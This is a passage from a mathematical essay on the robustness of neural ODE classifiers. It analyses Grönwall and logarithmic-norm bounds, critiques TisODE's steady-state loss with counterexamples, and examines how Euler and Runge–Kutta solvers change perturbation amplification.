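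Researchers who use neural networks to learn velocities for other purposes run into the same exponential. Howard proves a more general inequality for two solutions that follow different velocities. If the velocities differ by at most ε, the ceiling gains a second term:

r(T) ≤ r(0) e^(LT) + (ε/L)(e^(LT) − 1)

With L = 5, T = 1 and ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.29, so a velocity error of 0.01 could shift the end state by nearly thirty times as much. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) points out that a network modelling a physical system can match the true velocity closely and still produce diverging solutions if its L is large. For generative models, *Mimicking diffusion processes with differential equations* (2026) compares an estimate of this kind with one that avoids the exponentially large constant but improves only logarithmically as the error falls. It concludes that neither is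 quantitatively useful at realistic error levels.

### Three systems with the same Lipschitz constant

A large ceiling does not mean that perturbations actually grow. Consider three systems in the plane, each with T = 1:

- Expansion: dx/dt = 5x, dy/dt = 5y
- Rotation: dx/dt = −5y, dy/dt = 5x
- Contraction: dx/dt = −5x, dy/dt = −5y

The expansion, rotation and contraction systems are all time-invariant with L = 5, and their solutions never cross. The Grönwall bound on the amplification factor is e⁵, or about 148, for each. Expansion multiplies every distance by e⁵, which equals the bound. Rotation turns the plane through 5 radians and leaves every distance unchanged, so its amplification factor is 1. Contraction multiplies every distance by e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, so the bound is too large by a factor of about 22,026.

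Because expansion reaches the bound, L and T alone cannot give a tighter one. But a classifier with LT = 10 may still be stable. The exponential bound is too weak to guarantee its robustness, but that doesn't prove it is fragile. Proving fragility requires finding a perturbation that the flow stretches and showing that the stretching changes the label.

Reversing time turns f into −f, which has the same Lipschitz constant, so an upper bound that depends only on L and T must hold for both a flow and its reversal. This can make the bound very loose. If a flow shrinks distances 148-fold, its reversal stretches them 148-fold, and the bound has to allow for that stretching. In his 1958 thesis on the errors of numerical solvers, Germund Dahlquist introduced the logarithmic norm to obtain error bounds that distinguish forward from reverse time, as Söderlind (2006) recounts in *The logarithmic norm.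 History and modern theory*.

### The logarithmic norm

The derivation of the Grönwall bound discards information when it replaces the inner product with a product of lengths. The difference between the two velocities may point along the gap between the solutions, across it or against it, and only the first case makes the gap grow. To keep this information, suppose that some number μ satisfies

⟨z₁ − z₂, f(z₁, t) − f(z₂, t)⟩ ≤ μ ‖z₁ − z₂‖²

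for all pairs of states and all times. This is a one-sided Lipschitz condition. It gives d(r²)/dt ≤ 2μ r², and multiplying by e^(−2μt) as before yields

r(T) ≤ e^(μT) r(0).

The smallest such μ is at most L and, unlike L, can be negative. When it is negative, the distance between any two solutions shrinks from the start.

One can find μ from the Jacobian of f. The logarithmic norm of a matrix A is

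μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h falls to zero,

where I is the identity matrix. For the equation dz/dt = Az, one Euler step of size h multiplies the gap between two states by the matrix I + hA. The logarithmic norm is therefore the fastest rate, relative to its length, at which a gap can begin to grow. For Euclidean distance it equals the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of A, the average of A and its transpose. The rest of A moves the end of a gap vector at right angles to the vector, which turns the gap without lengthening it. For a nonlinear f, the smallest valid μ is the largest logarithmic norm of the Jacobian over all states and times.

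For the three systems, the new bound is exact:

| System | L | Grönwall bound e^(LT) | μ | Bound e^(μT) | Actual amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 5 | 148 | 5 | 148 | 148 |
| Rotation | 5 | 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contraction | 5 | 148 | −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

The lower bound improves in the same way, with the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part replacing −L. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (De Marinis, Murari and colleagues, 2025) proves the inequality between inner products and eigenvalues that both bounds use. For the flow that turned a disc into a thin ellipse, the two eigenvalues are 5 and −5. The upper bound is again 148, and it cannot be lower because one direction grows by that factor.

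#### With an activation function

The three systems are linear, and a neural network is not. De Marinis and colleagues work out the logarithmic norm for dynamics with a single layer,

dz/dt = σ(Az + b),

where σ is an activation function that acts on each component separately. The Jacobian is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of σ at the current state. They choose σ so that every slope lies between some positive number m and 1. The largest logarithmic norm of DA over all such D is then a valid μ for every state.

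With m = 0.1 and A set to the matrix of each of the three systems in turn, L is still 5 in all three cases. Expansion keeps μ = 5 and its bound of 148, because every slope may equal 1. For contraction, every slope may be as low as 0.1, so μ rises from −5 to −0.5 and the bound from 0.0067 to 0.61. With a ReLU, whose slope can be zero, μ would rise to 0 and the bound would no longer guarantee that solutions move closer together.

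The bound for the rotation is larger when the activation function's slope differs between components. With a slope of 1 for the first component and 0.1 for the second, the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian are −5 and 0.5 instead of −5 and 5. They no longer cancel in the symmetric part, whose largest eigenvalue is 2.25, so the bound rises from 1 to 9.5. That is still far below 148, but distances are no longer guaranteed to stay the same. In a trained MNIST classifier of this type, De Marinis and colleagues found μ to be about 4.65, which allows perturbations to grow up to 105-fold.

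#### Where the sharper bound is still loose

The logarithmic norm assumes that a gap points in the worst direction at every moment. In the following system it cannot do so for long:

dx/dt = −x + 10y, dy/dt = −y, with T = 1

Here L is 10.1, so the Grönwall bound is about 24,000. The largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is 4, which gives a bound of 55. The true worst amplification is 3.7, because a gap in y produces a gap in x but decays as it does so.

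Both eigenvalues of the Jacobian itself, as opposed to its symmetric part, are −1. As *What Is the Logarithmic Norm?* (2022) explains, the eigenvalues determine long-run behaviour, while the logarithmic norm determines the initial rate of growth. At T = 1 the worst gap is close to its peak, but by T = 10 every gap has shrunk to less than half a percent of its original length. The origin is a stable equilibrium of the kind Kang and colleagues ask for, so stability of the equilibrium does not by itself prevent amplification at the time the classifier reads the state.

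Measuring distance differently can tighten the bound. If we measure the length of a gap as the square root of x² + 100y², which counts y ten times as heavily as x, the same system has a logarithmic norm of −0.5. Every gap therefore shrinks to at most 61% of its length by T = 1. Converting back to Euclidean distance adds at most a factor of ten, so the bound is 6.1 instead of 55.

A poor choice of norm loosens the bound, as the maximum norm does for rotations. This norm measures the largest change to any pixel, which is what image attacks usually limit. Its logarithmic norm is the largest total obtained by adding a diagonal entry of the Jacobian to the absolute values of the other entries in its row. For the rotation above this is 5, which gives the bound of 148 again, although turning the plane through 5 radians increases the maximum norm of a gap by a factor of at most 1.24. The enclosing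 box around the half-turn grew 23-fold for the same reason. The logarithmic norm there is π, and e^π is about 23.

These bounds hold for every input at once. For a single input, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which the flow stretches the most sensitive small perturbation up to time T. It is exact to first order, and Kuehn and Wöhrer use it as a local indicator of vulnerability.

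### Residual networks have the same ceiling

The convolutional networks that Yan and colleagues describe as having no bound contain residual blocks, and for these a bound takes two lines. Let each layer return z + h f(z, t), and let r be the distance between two states before the layer. Afterwards the distance is at most r + hLr, so N layers amplify it by at most

(1 + hL)^N.

Since 1 + hL is never larger than e^(hL), the residual network's bound of (1 + hL)^N is at most e^(LT) when N steps of size h cover the time T. With L = 5, h = 0.1 and N = 10, the residual network's bound is 58, against 148 for the differential equation. Over the same unit of time, 20 steps of size 0.05 give 87, 100 steps of size 0.01 give 132, and 1,000 steps of size 0.001 give 147. The Grönwall bound is the limit of the residual bound as h shrinks to zero with T fixed, so it also rests on the assumption that every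 layer stretches the perturbation by the largest possible factor.

If the layers have different Lipschitz constants, the bound is the product of the layers' factors 1 + hL. *Generalization Bound for a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Verma and Kumar, 2025) states the general rule as a version of Grönwall's lemma for sequences that also allows each layer to add its own error.

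In their experiments, Yan and colleagues solve the equation by Euler's method with steps of 0.1 up to T = 1, so their ODE block is a stack of ten residual layers that share their weights. The convolutional network they compare it with on MNIST has a single residual block with a step of 1 instead. If f had L = 5 in both, the bound would be 58 for the ODE block and 1 + 5 = 6 for the residual block. Training gives the two networks different weights, so the smaller bound does not mean the convolutional network is more robust. But it does have a bound, so the lack of one cannot explain why it was less robust.

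A further experiment matches the number of evaluations of f by comparing 20 Euler steps of 0.05 with 20 copies of one residual block. With L = 5, the Euler steps amplify the distance between neighbouring solutions by a factor of at most 87, while the bound for the copies is 6 to the power 20, or nearly 4 × 10¹⁵. This time the neural ODE has a much smaller bound, but the difference is due entirely to the step size, because 20 blocks with a step of 1 follow the same equation up to T = 20 instead of T = 1.

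Residual networks can lack a positive lower bound on the distance between outputs. A residual layer may shrink a distance r to (1 − hL)r, which guarantees a positive distance only if hL is below 1. With h = 1 and f(z) = −z, a single layer sends every input to zero. Distinct solutions of the differential equation can never merge in this way, so the contrast that Yan and colleagues draw holds for the lower bound, but that bound gives no protection against attacks.

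Yan and colleagues set aside a direct bound on L. They instead remove the time dependence of f and add a loss that makes states settle. Removing the time dependence does not by itself lower the bound e^(LT). The derivation is the same whether or not f depends on t, and expansion, with its 148-fold amplification, is already time-invariant.

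## Time-invariance and the steady-state loss in TisODE

Removing time from the dynamics makes solutions on the same path time-shifted copies of one another, though it does not lower the Grönwall bound. The distance between two such solutions is how far one of them moves during the time shift, and measuring it requires no Lipschitz constant. Yan and colleagues built TisODE (time-invariant steady neural ODE) on this way of comparing solutions.

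### From a shifted solution to a training loss

TisODE leaves out the extra channel that carries the time in the plain neural ODE, so dz/dt = f(z). Let z(t) be the solution for a training example. Suppose that a perturbation moves the starting state to a place the example would have reached anyway, z(T′) for some T′ between 0 and T, and let w(t) be the perturbed solution. The derivation then runs as follows:

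1. For every t, w(t) = z(t + T′), because both sides solve the same equation and agree at t = 0.
2. The two end states therefore differ by z(T + T′) − z(T), which is the example's own movement between T and T + T′.
3. This movement is the integral of f(z(t)) from T to T + T′. Replacing each component of f by its absolute value can only make the integral longer.
4. Extending the integral to 2T can only make it longer again, and it removes T′, which depends on the perturbation.

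The result is

‖w(T) − z(T)‖ ≤ ‖ ∫ |f(z(t))| dt ‖, with the integral running from T to 2T.

The right-hand side involves only the example's own solution, so one can compute it during training without knowing the perturbation. The steady-state loss is the sum of this quantity over the training set. Yan and colleagues add it to the classification loss with a weight of 0.1 and train on clean images and copies with added Gaussian noise. During training the solver must run to 2T, which takes 20 Euler steps instead of 10 at their step size of 0.1. In their tests, TisODE did somewhat better under attack than the plain neural ODE.

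The absolute values matter when a state moves in a loop. Suppose T = 1 and the state rotates once per unit of time. At t = 2 it is back where it was at t = 1, so its net movement is zero, but a perturbed solution that is half a turn ahead ends on the opposite side of the circle. With absolute values, a state at distance 1 from the centre contributes about 5.7 to the loss, which is more than the distance of 2 between the two solutions.

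The bound is small for dz/dt = −5z with z(0) = 1 and T = 1. This example contributes e⁻⁵ − e⁻¹⁰, or 0.0067, to the loss. Perturbing the starting state to z(0.02) = 0.905 changes it by 0.095 and changes the end state by 0.0006, well within the bound.

All four steps are correct. Yan and colleagues conclude from them that if the loss is small, the states on the example's path near its start will all end close to z(T), and that the model is therefore robust. The first claim follows from the derivation, but the second concerns perturbations that the derivation does not cover.

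### One direction out of thousands

The bound is useful for inputs on the example's own path, because these can still receive different labels, as Kuehn and Wöhrer observed. In the earlier example with velocity 1 everywhere and a decision boundary at 1.5, the input 0 contributes 1 to the steady-state loss and ends only 0.5 from the boundary, so the bound does not guarantee that inputs on its path share a label. If training had reduced an example's contribution below the distance from its endpoint to the boundary, every state on its path up to time T would receive the same label.

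The amplification of a small perturbation along the path has an exact formula. Moving the starting state forward by a distance ε puts it where the example would be after a time ε/‖f(z(0))‖. The end state moves forward by the same amount of time, which is a distance of about ε‖f(z(T))‖/‖f(z(0))‖. The amplification factor is therefore the speed at the end divided by the speed at the start. A low speed at time T makes this factor small, so the steady-state loss suppresses perturbations in the direction of travel.

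No such formula holds in any other direction. Consider

dx/dt = −5x, dy/dt = 5y, with T = 1

and a training example at (1, 0). It slides along the x-axis to (0.0067, 0) and contributes 0.0067 to the loss, as in the one-dimensional case. In its direction of travel the flow shrinks perturbations 148-fold. A perturbed input at (1, 0.01) nevertheless ends at (0.0067, 1.48), because across the path the flow stretches them 148-fold. The example's own solution always has y = 0, so nothing that one measures along it reveals this stretching.

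In the MNIST model the state has 64 channels, each about 13 pixels wide and high, so it has roughly 10,000 components. The path is a curve in that space, and an attacker has thousands of directions at right angles to it. An attacker may not even be able to stay on the path. Changing the 784 pixels of an image produces a set of feature vectors with at most 784 dimensions, and in a space of 10,000 dimensions a curve that starts on such a set will generally leave it at once and not come back. Unless training happens to align the path with this set, no perturbed image has features exactly on the original's path, so the derivation covers no real attack.

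By continuity, the bound almost holds for starting states very close to the path. How close they have to be depends on how much the flow stretches the gap between them and the path, which is what the argument was supposed to control.

Stretching across the path also occurs in trained neural ODEs. In the supplement to their paper on stable neural ODEs, Kang, Song and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of f at the starting states of a trained plain neural ODE. Many had positive real parts, so some gaps begin to grow there. The plot does not include TisODE, but no term in TisODE's loss acts directly on the Jacobian.

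### What time-invariance adds by itself

If the steady-state loss constrains so little, perhaps the other half of the design, the removal of time, does more. There is a standard reason to doubt it, which *Learning ODEs via Diffeomorphisms for Fast and Robust Integration* (2021) mentions in passing: adding one dimension to the state turns any time-dependent equation into a time-invariant one. Let s be a clock that starts at zero, and write

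dz/dt = f(z, s), ds/dt = 1.

The velocity of the enlarged state (z, s) depends only on that state, so the enlarged system is time-invariant. All inputs start with s = 0 and end with s = T, so s adds nothing to the distance between two solutions, and every amplification factor stays the same. A time-invariant neural ODE with one extra component can therefore change a perturbation in any way that a time-dependent one can.

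The shift argument is no longer useful after this change. A solution that starts at the enlarged state (z(T′), T′) is still a shifted copy of the original, but no input starts with the clock at T′. The clock also advances by T between T and 2T, so if it were counted in the steady-state loss, each example's contribution would be at least T. *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* makes a similar point about one of its theorems, which lists maps that no time-invariant flow can produce. Appending a clock does not extend the theorem to time-dependent flows, because the clock enlarges the state space and never returns to an earlier value. So time-invariance restricts the flow only if the state space stays the same size.

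Even then, the change to the network is small. *Time Dependence in Non-Autonomous Neural ODEs* (2020) observes that a network need not use the time input. In the MNIST model, each 3 × 3 convolution that takes the time channel as input has 576 weights for it, out of about 140,000 in the whole model. Setting those weights to zero makes the dynamics time-invariant, so the plain model could have learned such dynamics too.

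Liu, Lü and Zuazua (2026) prove in *Autonomous Flows* that, in two or more dimensions, a single time-invariant velocity field can still carry any finite set of distinct inputs to any distinct targets at any chosen time T > 0. A sum of sufficiently many ReLU units can represent the field. The proof arranges the points on rotating circles, deforms the space so that the circles pass through the actual inputs and targets, and then adds small corrections until every end state is exact.

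If two inputs are 0.001 apart and their targets are 1 apart, some time-invariant neural ODE will therefore increase the distance between them by a factor of 1,000. The theorem also applies to any smaller positive distance between the inputs. Their upper bound on the number of units grows faster than exponentially with the number of points, so a network of a given size may not be able to perform every such task, but that limit would come from the network's size.

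The same paper identifies a map that time-invariance does prevent and that would have suppressed perturbations. Take two separate balls of radius δ, centred at a and b. No time-invariant flow can send the first ball into a smaller ball around b and, in the same time T, the second into a smaller ball around a. Suppose one did. After 2T, the ball around a would have returned to a smaller ball around a, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some state p in it would be back where it began. The solution from p would then repeat for ever, and each state on it would also return to itself after 2T. On its way to the ball around b, this solution has to leave the larger ball around a, so it passes through a state q that is in the larger ball but outside the smaller one. After 2T, the flow must take q into the smaller ball, as it does everything in the larger ball, but it must also return q to itself,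 which is a contradiction.

A time-dependent flow in the plane can do the task in two stages, first exchanging the balls with a half-turn and then pulling points towards each centre. A classifier rarely needs the exchange, since its last layer can attach either label to either place. Still, requiring time-invariance rules out a robust flow map in this case, even though the theorem on finite sets shows that it does not limit how much a flow can stretch.

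### Slow after T, separated before T

The steady-state loss measures how fast a state moves between T and 2T, but the damage to a classifier has happened by T. Kuehn and Wöhrer followed the separation over time in their time-invariant model of the two crescents, which ran to T = 10. The largest exponential rates appeared over short intervals at the start, and the curved shape of the decision boundary was visible in the stretching after about half the time. For this model, a steady-state loss would cover the period from 10 to 20, long after the two classes had parted.

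A flow that comes to rest is more likely to have been abrupt earlier than gentle throughout. If an example contributed exactly zero to the loss, f would be zero at z(T). The constant solution at z(T) would then be in the same state as the example at time T, so by uniqueness the two solutions would be identical and the example would never have moved. A steady-state loss of zero on the whole training set therefore means that the ODE block leaves every training example where it was.

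A small positive loss permits movement, but L must then be large. Applying the lower half of Grönwall's inequality to a solution and a copy of it shifted by a tiny amount of time shows that the speed can fall by a factor of at most e^L per unit of time. An example that travels a distance of 1 by T = 1 and has slowed to a speed of 0.01 by then needs an L of at least 6.5, which puts the Grönwall bound at about 650. Yan and colleagues introduced the loss because L was hard to bound directly, yet for any example that the block moves appreciably, a lower steady-state loss requires a higher L. The general exponential bound therefore cannot certify the robustness of a TisODE that moves its data and then brings them to rest, even if its dynamics contract.

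#### The identity map

Kang and colleagues give a counterexample in which the state never changes. If every weight of f is zero, then f = 0. The dynamics are time-invariant, solutions with different starting states stay apart, and the steady-state loss is zero for every input. The ODE block therefore meets all the conditions, but its flow map is the identity, so each perturbation reaches the classifier at its original size.

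They object that no state here is a stable equilibrium in the sense they need, which requires every eigenvalue of the Jacobian at the equilibrium to have a negative real part. Many textbooks also call an equilibrium "Lyapunov-stable" if nearby states merely stay close, and every state meets that standard when f = 0. They also prove a limit on their own remedy. If the features fill an open region, no continuous f can make almost all of them stable equilibria, because f would have to be zero throughout the region, and so would its Jacobian.

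The identity map only partly refutes TisODE. It shows that the conditions do not guarantee that perturbations shrink, but it leaves their size unchanged, so small changes in the features stay small, as Yan and colleagues wanted. A defender could say that the conditions at least prevent perturbations from growing, so a stronger counterexample has to amplify them while keeping the loss low.

### Two basins of attraction

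Let the state be a single number, with

dx/dt = 10(x − x³) and T = 1.

The velocity is zero at −1, 0 and 1. Positive states move towards 1 and negative states towards −1, while a state at 0 stays there. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting states it attracts, so the basins of −1 and 1 meet at 0. The velocity is Lipschitz between −1 and 1, and solutions that start there stay there, so they are unique and keep their order.

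The equation has an exact solution. Writing u for 1/x² turns it into du/dt = −20(u − 1), which gives

x(t) = x(0) / √( x(0)² + (1 − x(0)²) e^(−20t) ).

Two inputs at 0.01 and −0.01 reach 0.99999 and −0.99999 at time T, so the gap between them grows from 0.02 to about 2, a factor of about 100. The gap grows this much even though the dynamics are time-invariant, no solutions cross, and the steady-state loss is close to zero because each state moves only another 0.00001 between T and 2T.

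Pairs that start closer to 0 separate even more strongly:

| Starting states | End states | Amplification factor | Steady-state loss per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | ±1.0000 | 10 | 0.0000001 |
| ±0.01 | ±0.99999 | 100 | 0.00001 |
| ±0.001 | ±0.999 | 999 | 0.001 |
| ±0.0001 | ±0.91 | 9,100 | 0.089 |
| ±0.00001 | ±0.22 | 21,500 | 0.785 |

The loss does rise for states that start extremely close to 0, because they have not settled by time T. But it exceeds 0.05 only for states that start within about 0.00014 of the boundary. If training examples were spread evenly between −1 and 1, about one in 7,200 would be that close.

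With a general speed c in place of the factor 10, speeding up the dynamics makes the strip thinner. An example that starts at 0.5 contributes 0.13 to the loss when c = 1 and about 0.000000003 when c = 10, while the stretching at the boundary, e^c, rises from 2.7 to 22,026. Training could therefore reduce the steady-state loss either by slowing the dynamics towards the identity map or by speeding them up until every example has arrived before T. If the classification loss favours well-separated end states, it favours faster dynamics.

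The amplification by itself does not make this classifier worse. Because the flow keeps the sign of x, a decision boundary at 0 labels every input the same with or without the ODE block. An input at 0.01 still tolerates a perturbation of just under 0.01, but its end state is now one unit from the boundary, practically the same distance as for an input that started at 0.9. In the notation of the first section, A and d have grown together, so d alone no longer indicates which inputs are close to being misclassified.

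### What the loss does for dense or noisy data

The examples so far evaluated the loss at a few chosen states, but TisODE's training set was more varied. On MNIST, Yan and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 50, 75 or 100 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. A noisy copy usually starts away from the clean image's path, so its loss term provides information about other directions.

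Evaluating the steady-state loss at noisy inputs as well rules out some of the dangerous cases. In the example that contracted along x and expanded along y, the training input at (1, 0) had a loss of 0.0067. A noisy copy at (1, 0.01) reaches y = 1.48 at time T and y = 220 at time 2T, so it adds about 219 to the loss. Training with a steady-state loss would not settle on such a flow. More generally, if neighbouring solutions are still separating exponentially after T, at least one of them must be moving, and a loss evaluated at both penalises that motion unless the expansion stops by T.

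When states do settle at separate attracting equilibria, most perturbations shrink. Under the two-basin dynamics, inputs at 0.4 and 0.6 start 0.2 apart and end about 0.000000004 apart. Any perturbation that keeps an input well inside its basin nearly disappears by T, so an input's safety depends mainly on how far it lies from the basin's edge. This shrinkage could well account for part of TisODE's advantage over the plain neural ODE.

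The steady-state loss does not control that distance. To see this, move the edge of the basins from 0 to a general position b:

dx/dt = 10(x + 1)(x − b)(1 − x).

With b = 0 this is the equation from before. Suppose that the training examples of one class start at −0.5 and those of the other at 0.5. With b = 0, each can move by up to 0.5 before it changes basin. With b = 0.45, the examples at 0.5 have a margin of only 0.05, and a perturbed input at 0.44 ends close to −1. The unperturbed examples at 0.5 still get close to 1 early enough that they contribute only about 0.0002 to the steady-state loss. The classification loss hardly changes either, because the end states of both classes are almost the same as with b = 0. Minimizing these two losses therefore does little to favor the wide margin over the narrow one.

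Noisy copies supply such a reason when they land beyond the edge, because the model then misclassifies them during training. But the correction comes from the classification loss, which would penalize these errors in any network. The noise also moves an image only a short distance in any particular direction. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, noise of standard deviation 50 to 100 on the original 0 to 255 scale typically shifts an image by 0.2 to 0.4 along a given direction. An attack of 0.3 per pixel can shift it by up to 8.4, if the limits on pixel values allow it. Nearly all the noisy copies would therefore fall short of a basin edge 2 units away in one direction, even though the edge is well within the attack's range.

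Nor does the loss force the flow to have separate basins. The earlier construction dy/dt = g(x), which reproduces the class scores g(x) of any ordinary network, would incur a steady-state loss, because y goes on moving after T at the same speed as before. A small change removes the penalty:

dx/dt = 0, dy/dt = 10(g(x) − y), with y(0) = 0 and T = 1.

Now y approaches g(x) and stops. By time T it has covered 99.995% of the distance, and by 2T it moves only another 0.005%. The loss is close to zero for every image, including noisy copies and adversarial examples, so more data would not expose a problem. The dynamics are time-invariant and Lipschitz, and their solutions never cross. As before, adversarial examples for g are also adversarial for the model.

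Each image here has its own equilibrium, and these equilibria form a continuous surface. A perturbation moves the end state along that surface to another equilibrium. Every state comes to rest, but neighbouring states may come to rest far apart. Ruling this out requires a condition on how f differs between neighbouring states, such as a negative logarithmic norm, whereas the steady-state loss restricts only the size of f along each solution.

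## What numerical solvers and the surrounding layers change

The non-crossing theorem applies to exact solutions. An ODE with a trained f rarely has a closed-form solution, so a computer approximates it in steps. Yan and colleagues chose ten Euler steps of 0.1 as a compromise between limiting computation and approximating a continuous flow. Whether two computed states can meet depends on the step size.

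### When an Euler step keeps states apart

Suppose that two states z₁ and z₂ land on the same state after one Euler step of size h:

z₁ + h f(z₁) = z₂ + h f(z₂)

Moving the states to one side and the velocities to the other, then taking lengths, gives

‖z₁ − z₂‖ = h ‖f(z₂) − f(z₁)‖ ≤ hL ‖z₁ − z₂‖.

If hL is below 1, this is possible only when the distance is zero, so the step is one-to-one, and so is any sequence of such steps. With h = 0.1, the condition holds when L is below 10. The same proof works when f depends on time, because both states take the step at the same time.

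Above that limit the property can fail. With f(z) = −10z and h = 0.1, a single step sends every state to 0. With f(z) = −20z and the same h, each step sends z to −z, so the states 1 and −1 change places. The exact solutions of both equations decay towards zero and never meet. After ten steps of −20z the two states are back where they began, but they would stay swapped if f became zero after the first step. A solver can therefore perform the swap that Dupont and colleagues proved impossible for any neural ODE on the line.

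The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With f(z) = 50z, hL is 5, but each step multiplies the state by 6, so no two states merge. Two states merge only if their velocities differ by exactly 1/h times the gap between them, in the direction that closes it. This can happen only in dynamics that compress the state space quickly, and it cannot happen if the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the Jacobian stays above −1/h, which is −10 here.

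The two-basin example, dx/dt = 10(x − x³), is one of these. An Euler step of 0.1 turns x into 2x − x³, which sends both 1 and 0.618 to 1. The solver also overshoots. An input at 0.01 reaches 1.017 after ten steps and then alternates between about 0.982 and 1.017, so its steady-state loss is about 0.34, compared with 0.00001 for the exact solution. The loss would therefore penalize dynamics this fast in a model that uses Yan and colleagues' solver. Halving the speed removes the overshoot. Inputs at 0.1 and −0.1 then reach 1 and −1 almost exactly within ten steps. The gap between them still grows tenfold, and the loss is below 10⁻¹⁰.

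More elaborate solvers have conditions of the same kind. Ehrhardt, Gottschalk and Riedlinger (2025), in *Numerical and Statistical Analysis of NeuralODE with Runge-Kutta Time Integration*, study generative models, where the formula for the probability density breaks down if a solver step is not invertible. Their solver is a second-order Runge–Kutta method, which takes a trial half-step and uses the velocity found there for the whole step:

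z + h f(z + (h/2) f(z))

The term that the step adds to z differs between two states by at most hL(1 + hL/2) times the distance between them. The paper proves that the step is bijective, meaning one-to-one and able to reach every state, if this factor is below 1. This holds when hL < √3 − 1, or about 0.73, which the paper simplifies to the stricter condition h < 1/(2L). At h = 0.1, L must be below 7.3, or below 5 under the stricter condition.

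This condition is also stricter than some dynamics need. For f(z) = −az, the Runge–Kutta step multiplies z by 1 − ah + (ah)²/2, which is never less than one half, so the step is bijective for any h. In practice, a usable value for L is hard to find. For a network with two layers of ten units and weights between −1 and 1, the general formula in the same analysis gives an upper bound on L of about 4 × 10¹⁰. Guaranteeing bijectivity with that bound would take about 80 billion steps.

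One can instead constrain L during training. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (*Invertible Residual Networks*, 2018) did this for residual networks, whose step size is 1, by rescaling the weight matrices so that each correction had a Lipschitz constant below 1. In a one-dimensional illustration, the states of a standard residual network crossed and merged, while those of the constrained network did not. The constrained networks classified MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 about as accurately as ordinary ones.

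Non-crossing therefore does not distinguish neural ODEs from residual networks. It also protects the constrained networks no better, since ten layers with L close to 1 can still amplify a perturbation nearly 1,024-fold.

### How the solver changes amplification

A solver can change the amplification factor even when no states merge. The table compares exact solutions at T = 1 with the results of ten Euler steps of 0.1.

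| Dynamics | L | Exact amplification | Amplification by ten Euler steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion, f = 5z | 5 | 148 | 58 |
| Rotation at 5 radians per unit of time | 5 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Contraction, f = −5z | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.00098 |
| Contraction, f = −10z | 10 | 0.000045 | 0 |
| Contraction, f = −20z | 20 | 0.000000002 | 1 |
| Contraction, f = −30z | 30 | 10⁻¹³ | 1,024 |

The exact flow for −30z shrinks any perturbation almost to zero, but the Euler solver overshoots zero by more at every step and magnifies the perturbation a thousandfold. The problem is milder for rotation, where each Euler step follows a tangent to the circle and ends slightly outside it, so distances triple by T = 1.

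The logarithmic norm μ still gives a bound if one allows for the step size. Expanding the squared distance after one Euler step shows that the step amplifies distances by a factor of at most

√(1 + 2hμ + h²L²).

This bound is exact for the expansion, the rotation and all the contractions in the table. When μ is negative, distances are certain to shrink only if h is below −2μ/L², which is 0.4 for −5z and 0.067 for −30z. A proof that the exact flow contracts is therefore not enough to certify the network that a computer runs, so De Marinis and colleagues explicitly assume that the solver preserves the stability of the differential equation.

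### Models that depend on their solver

For a fixed f, the computed states approach the exact ones as the steps shrink. But training adjusts f while the step size stays fixed, so it can produce dynamics that work only with that step size. Ott, Katiyar and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *ResNet After All?* by changing the solver after training. If a model's predictions come from a differential equation, a more accurate solver should leave them almost unchanged.

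Their models applied a single time-invariant ODE block directly to the input, without a feature extractor, and followed it with a linear classifier. They trained these models on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and on artificial data in which the innermost and outermost of three concentric spheres formed one class and the middle sphere the other. For training, they used Euler's method and a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, each with a range of step sizes.

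When Ott and colleagues tested models with the same solver used in training, step size had no clear effect on accuracy. When they switched to a finer solver, accuracy fell sharply for models trained with coarse steps but not for those trained with small enough steps. The threshold lay between 65 and 129 evaluations of f for the two-dimensional spheres, between 17 and 33 for CIFAR-10, and, according to the first version of *ResNet After All?* (2020), between 9 and 16 for MNIST. Models trained with solvers that choose their own step sizes generally depended on their training solver in the same way when the error tolerance was loose. Such solvers may also hide gradients from attackers.

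In a model trained on the spheres with only two steps of 1/2, computed paths from different classes crossed, which exact paths of a time-invariant equation cannot do. The steps were longer than the distance over which f changed direction, so the solver skipped bends that the exact solutions would have followed. The classifier relied on these crossings to separate the classes. With steps of 1/4, the end states moved and the same classifier could no longer tell the classes apart.

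Two computed paths can cross without their inputs having merged. In the rotation from the table, hL is 0.5, so each Euler step is one-to-one. The first step from (1, 0) runs straight to (1, 0.5), and the first step from (1.01, 0.1) runs straight to (0.96, 0.605). These segments cross near (1, 0.2), but the two states pass that point at different times. The exact paths are circles of different radii that never meet, so the crossing is evidence of solver error.

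The absence of crossings is weak evidence too. Ott and colleagues constructed a time-invariant Lipschitz velocity field whose computed paths crossed with a step size of 1/2, but not with 1 or 1/32. They also found that a classifier can exploit solver error without any crossing. In an example with four points, the exact solutions spiral outwards ever faster, and Euler's method introduces errors in how far they turn. The accumulated error made the two classes linearly separable with a step size of about 0.003, but not with about 0.0003.

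They therefore recommend comparing accuracy under two solvers instead of looking for crossings. Their training procedure does this every 50 iterations. If the accuracies differ by more than ten percentage points, it halves the step size; otherwise it lengthens it slightly. On CIFAR-10, the procedure used an average of 21.9 evaluations of f and reached 55.0% accuracy, about the same as a search over fixed step sizes.

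Ott and colleagues cite TisODE as a case where the distinction matters, because crossing paths do no harm if accuracy is the only aim, but a method that draws on the theory of differential equations needs paths that do not cross. The ten steps in Yan and colleagues' classifiers fall inside the 9-to-16 range for MNIST, but this does not settle whether those classifiers behave like differential equations, because their ODE blocks act on 64 channels of features and use a different f. Running the trained classifiers again with 100 steps of 0.01 would test this and take little compute. If many predictions changed, a theorem about exact solutions could not explain the robustness of the ten-step networks.

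Finite steps also cause a problem for TisODE, whose derivation treats a perturbed solution as a time-shifted copy of the original. For a nonlinear f, computed solutions generally have this property only when the shift is a whole number of steps, because otherwise the solver evaluates f at different states for the two solutions.

### From pixels to features and from states to scores

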